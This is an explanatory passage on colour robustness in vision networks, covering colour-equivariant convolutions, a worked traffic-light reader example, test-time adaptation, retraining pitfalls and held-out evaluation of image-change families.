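A network that ignores colour can't sort anything by colour. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, therefore aimed for *equivariance*. A network layer Φ is equivariant to a change T if

Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x)

so changing the image x changes the layer's output in a known way, T′. If T′ leaves the output as it was, the layer is *invariant*, which means that it ignores the change.

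Their network applies three versions of each filter, with colours rotated by 0°, 120° and 240°. The versions share one set of weights, so whatever the network learns about the shape of a red 4 also applies to green and blue ones. It stores the three results separately, and a 120° hue rotation of the image moves each result to the next slot. With 3 × 3 pixel filters, a layer needs about four times as many multiplications and a third more weights.

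The researchers tested this on 30 classes, the ten digits in each of three colours, with many training images for some classes and very few for others. The equivariant network averaged 91.4% accuracy and a standard network 71.6%. A network that received greyscale images scored 24.2%, and a version of the equivariant network that merged the three results at the end scored 29.4%. Neither of these last two can tell the colours apart, so they have to guess among three equally common answers and can't average more than 33.3%.

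Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, found a flaw in this design when it uses more than three hues. Rotating a filter's colours by 60°, for example, can push some values outside the permitted range. The program then has to move them back, so rotating by −60° no longer restores the original filter. The researchers rotated the image's hues instead, which reduced the error more than a thousandfold. They also extended the method to shifts in saturation and lightness.

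A design protects a network only against the changes its formula covers, so even this extended network isn't built for negatives. A shift moves all colours in the same direction, whereas a negative replaces a lightness of L with 1 − L.

Developers can also separate the object detector from the controller, which decides what to do about the objects, as with the Atari agents that received object masks. If a robot built this way fails on changed images, the tester can find the faulty part by giving the controller a correct list of objects. If the robot then succeeds, the object detector needs repair. However, the controller can't use anything the list leaves out, such as a wet patch on the floor.

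### A traffic-light reader that ignores hue

A developer can make a traffic-light reader withstand any change of hue by removing hue from its input. The reader can still find the lit lamp by brightness, but it has to tell red from green by the lamp's position in the housing.

Suppose that red and green are equally common, there is no yellow, and the whole upright housing is visible in 90% of images. The other 10% are taken at night and show only the lit lamp, so a reader that doesn't use hue has to guess. It is right in 90% + 5% = 95% of cases. The table compares it with a reader that uses only hue, and with one that uses both cues and stops the car if they disagree.

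| Reader | Normal colours | Red and green exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Hue only | 100% right | 100% wrong |
| Position only | 95% right, 5% wrong | 95% right, 5% wrong |
| Both cues | 100% right | 90% forced stop, 10% wrong |

The hue reader's error rate equals the share of images with exchanged colours, while the position reader's is always 5%. Ignoring hue therefore reduces errors only if more than 5% of images have exchanged colours. In a car with a working camera, ignoring hue would cause more errors than it prevents.

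The reader that uses both cues is wrong in only a share 0.1q of cases, but it stops the car needlessly at some green lights when the colours are wrong. It also can't protect the car at night, when hue is the only cue left. If somebody mounts the camera upside down, the position reader mistakes red for green whenever it can see the housing, so a flip is now more dangerous than a hue rotation. The tester should therefore check a repaired system against changes to the cue it now relies on.

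### Adapting in use

Some systems can adjust to a new camera after deployment. The mildest method recalculates the averages and standard deviations in batch normalisation from the new images and leaves all other weights alone. If a change turns every output a of a filter into ga + h, with g above zero, then the average becomes gμ + h and the standard deviation gσ, and the normalised value is

(ga + h − gμ − h) / gσ = (a − μ)/σ

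as before. This can cancel a uniform change in brightness or contrast. It can't cancel a negative, which changes an edge filter's output from a to −a, so the normalised value still has the wrong sign. A tint is an intermediate case, because it changes the channels by different factors and a filter mixes them.

Recalculating the averages also goes wrong when the scene changes but the camera doesn't. If a sorting robot receives only ripe tomatoes for an hour, strong red becomes the norm in the new averages, an error much like the correction that turned both crates grey. A developer can limit this by updating the averages slowly and only from varied scenes.

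A more drastic method retrains the model on its own answers to the new images. This works only if most of those answers are right. The network for coloured traffic signs got 12.7% of negatives right, so about seven in eight of its new labels would be wrong, and retraining on them would reinforce the mistakes. People wearing inverting goggles had a more reliable way to correct their mistakes, because they could feel whether they had touched a cup. A robot can similarly check its answers using its grip sensors or a card of known colours placed in view.

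Retraining can also make a model lose accuracy on normal images, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Hosseini and colleagues suggest training on a mix of old and new data to reduce this, which in their experiments gave better results on negative digits than training in two stages. The developer should keep a copy of the original model and a fixed set of labelled images, both normal and changed. If accuracy on either kind drops after an update, they can go back to the earlier version.

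Users can adapt a vision-language model to a new type of image without changing its weights by describing the image type in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues added a note on what the colours or shades mean, for example that they represent distance. Averaged over the five models before and after their training, the note raised accuracy on questions that need such knowledge by 32.75 points for depth images, 15.4 for thermal images and 3.05 for X-rays. The models probably need the note less for X-rays because their training included many of them. A note that a picture is a negative might help in the same way, but only if someone has correctly identified it as one. Testers should therefore also try a wrong note and count how many correct answers become incorrect.

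### Keeping one family of changes for the final test

If developers train and test a system on hue rotations, a good score shows only that the training worked. To estimate how the system would handle a change nobody foresaw, they should keep a whole family of changes out of training and test on that family.

Researchers can begin by sorting the changes into families such as hue, light and dark, blur and noise, and camera position. Holding out single angles from training isn't enough, because a network trained on rotations of 90° and 180° has learned nearly the same thing as one trained on 135°. Families can also overlap. A colour negative includes a 180° hue rotation, so greyscale images and their negatives are a cleaner test for a network trained on hue rotations.

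The developers then train on all but one family, choose their settings without looking at the family left out, and test on it once. If they adjust the design after a poor score, that family has become part of development, and they need another for the final test. With enough computing time, they can train several copies, each with a different family left out, to see whether the result depends on which one is missing.

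Developers can prepare a system for a type of image change through its design as well as its training data. Le and Kayal's edge units scored 76.3% on negatives without training on any, but they had chosen the absolute value so that reversing an edge would make no difference. Their network trained on shifted colours is a fairer test, and its 51.3% on negatives is a better guide to unforeseen changes than its 80.5% on shifted colours. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, one type of artificial image came from the same program as the training images, with different settings, so the thermal and X-ray results are stronger evidence.

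A report should give results separately for each family of changes, because an average can hide a loss. Huang and colleagues retrained their robot model without certain camera positions. On the missing positions, the penalty for disagreement helped when the camera was moved further round the table, moved further away or turned further. But the camera had been raised by only 8° in training, and when the researchers raised it by 15°, the model with the penalty did worse than the one without it in both of the copies they trained. Its success with the usual camera also fell, which had not happened when training covered the full range of positions. Before using such a model, a developer would need to know how high the camera in the new workplace will be.
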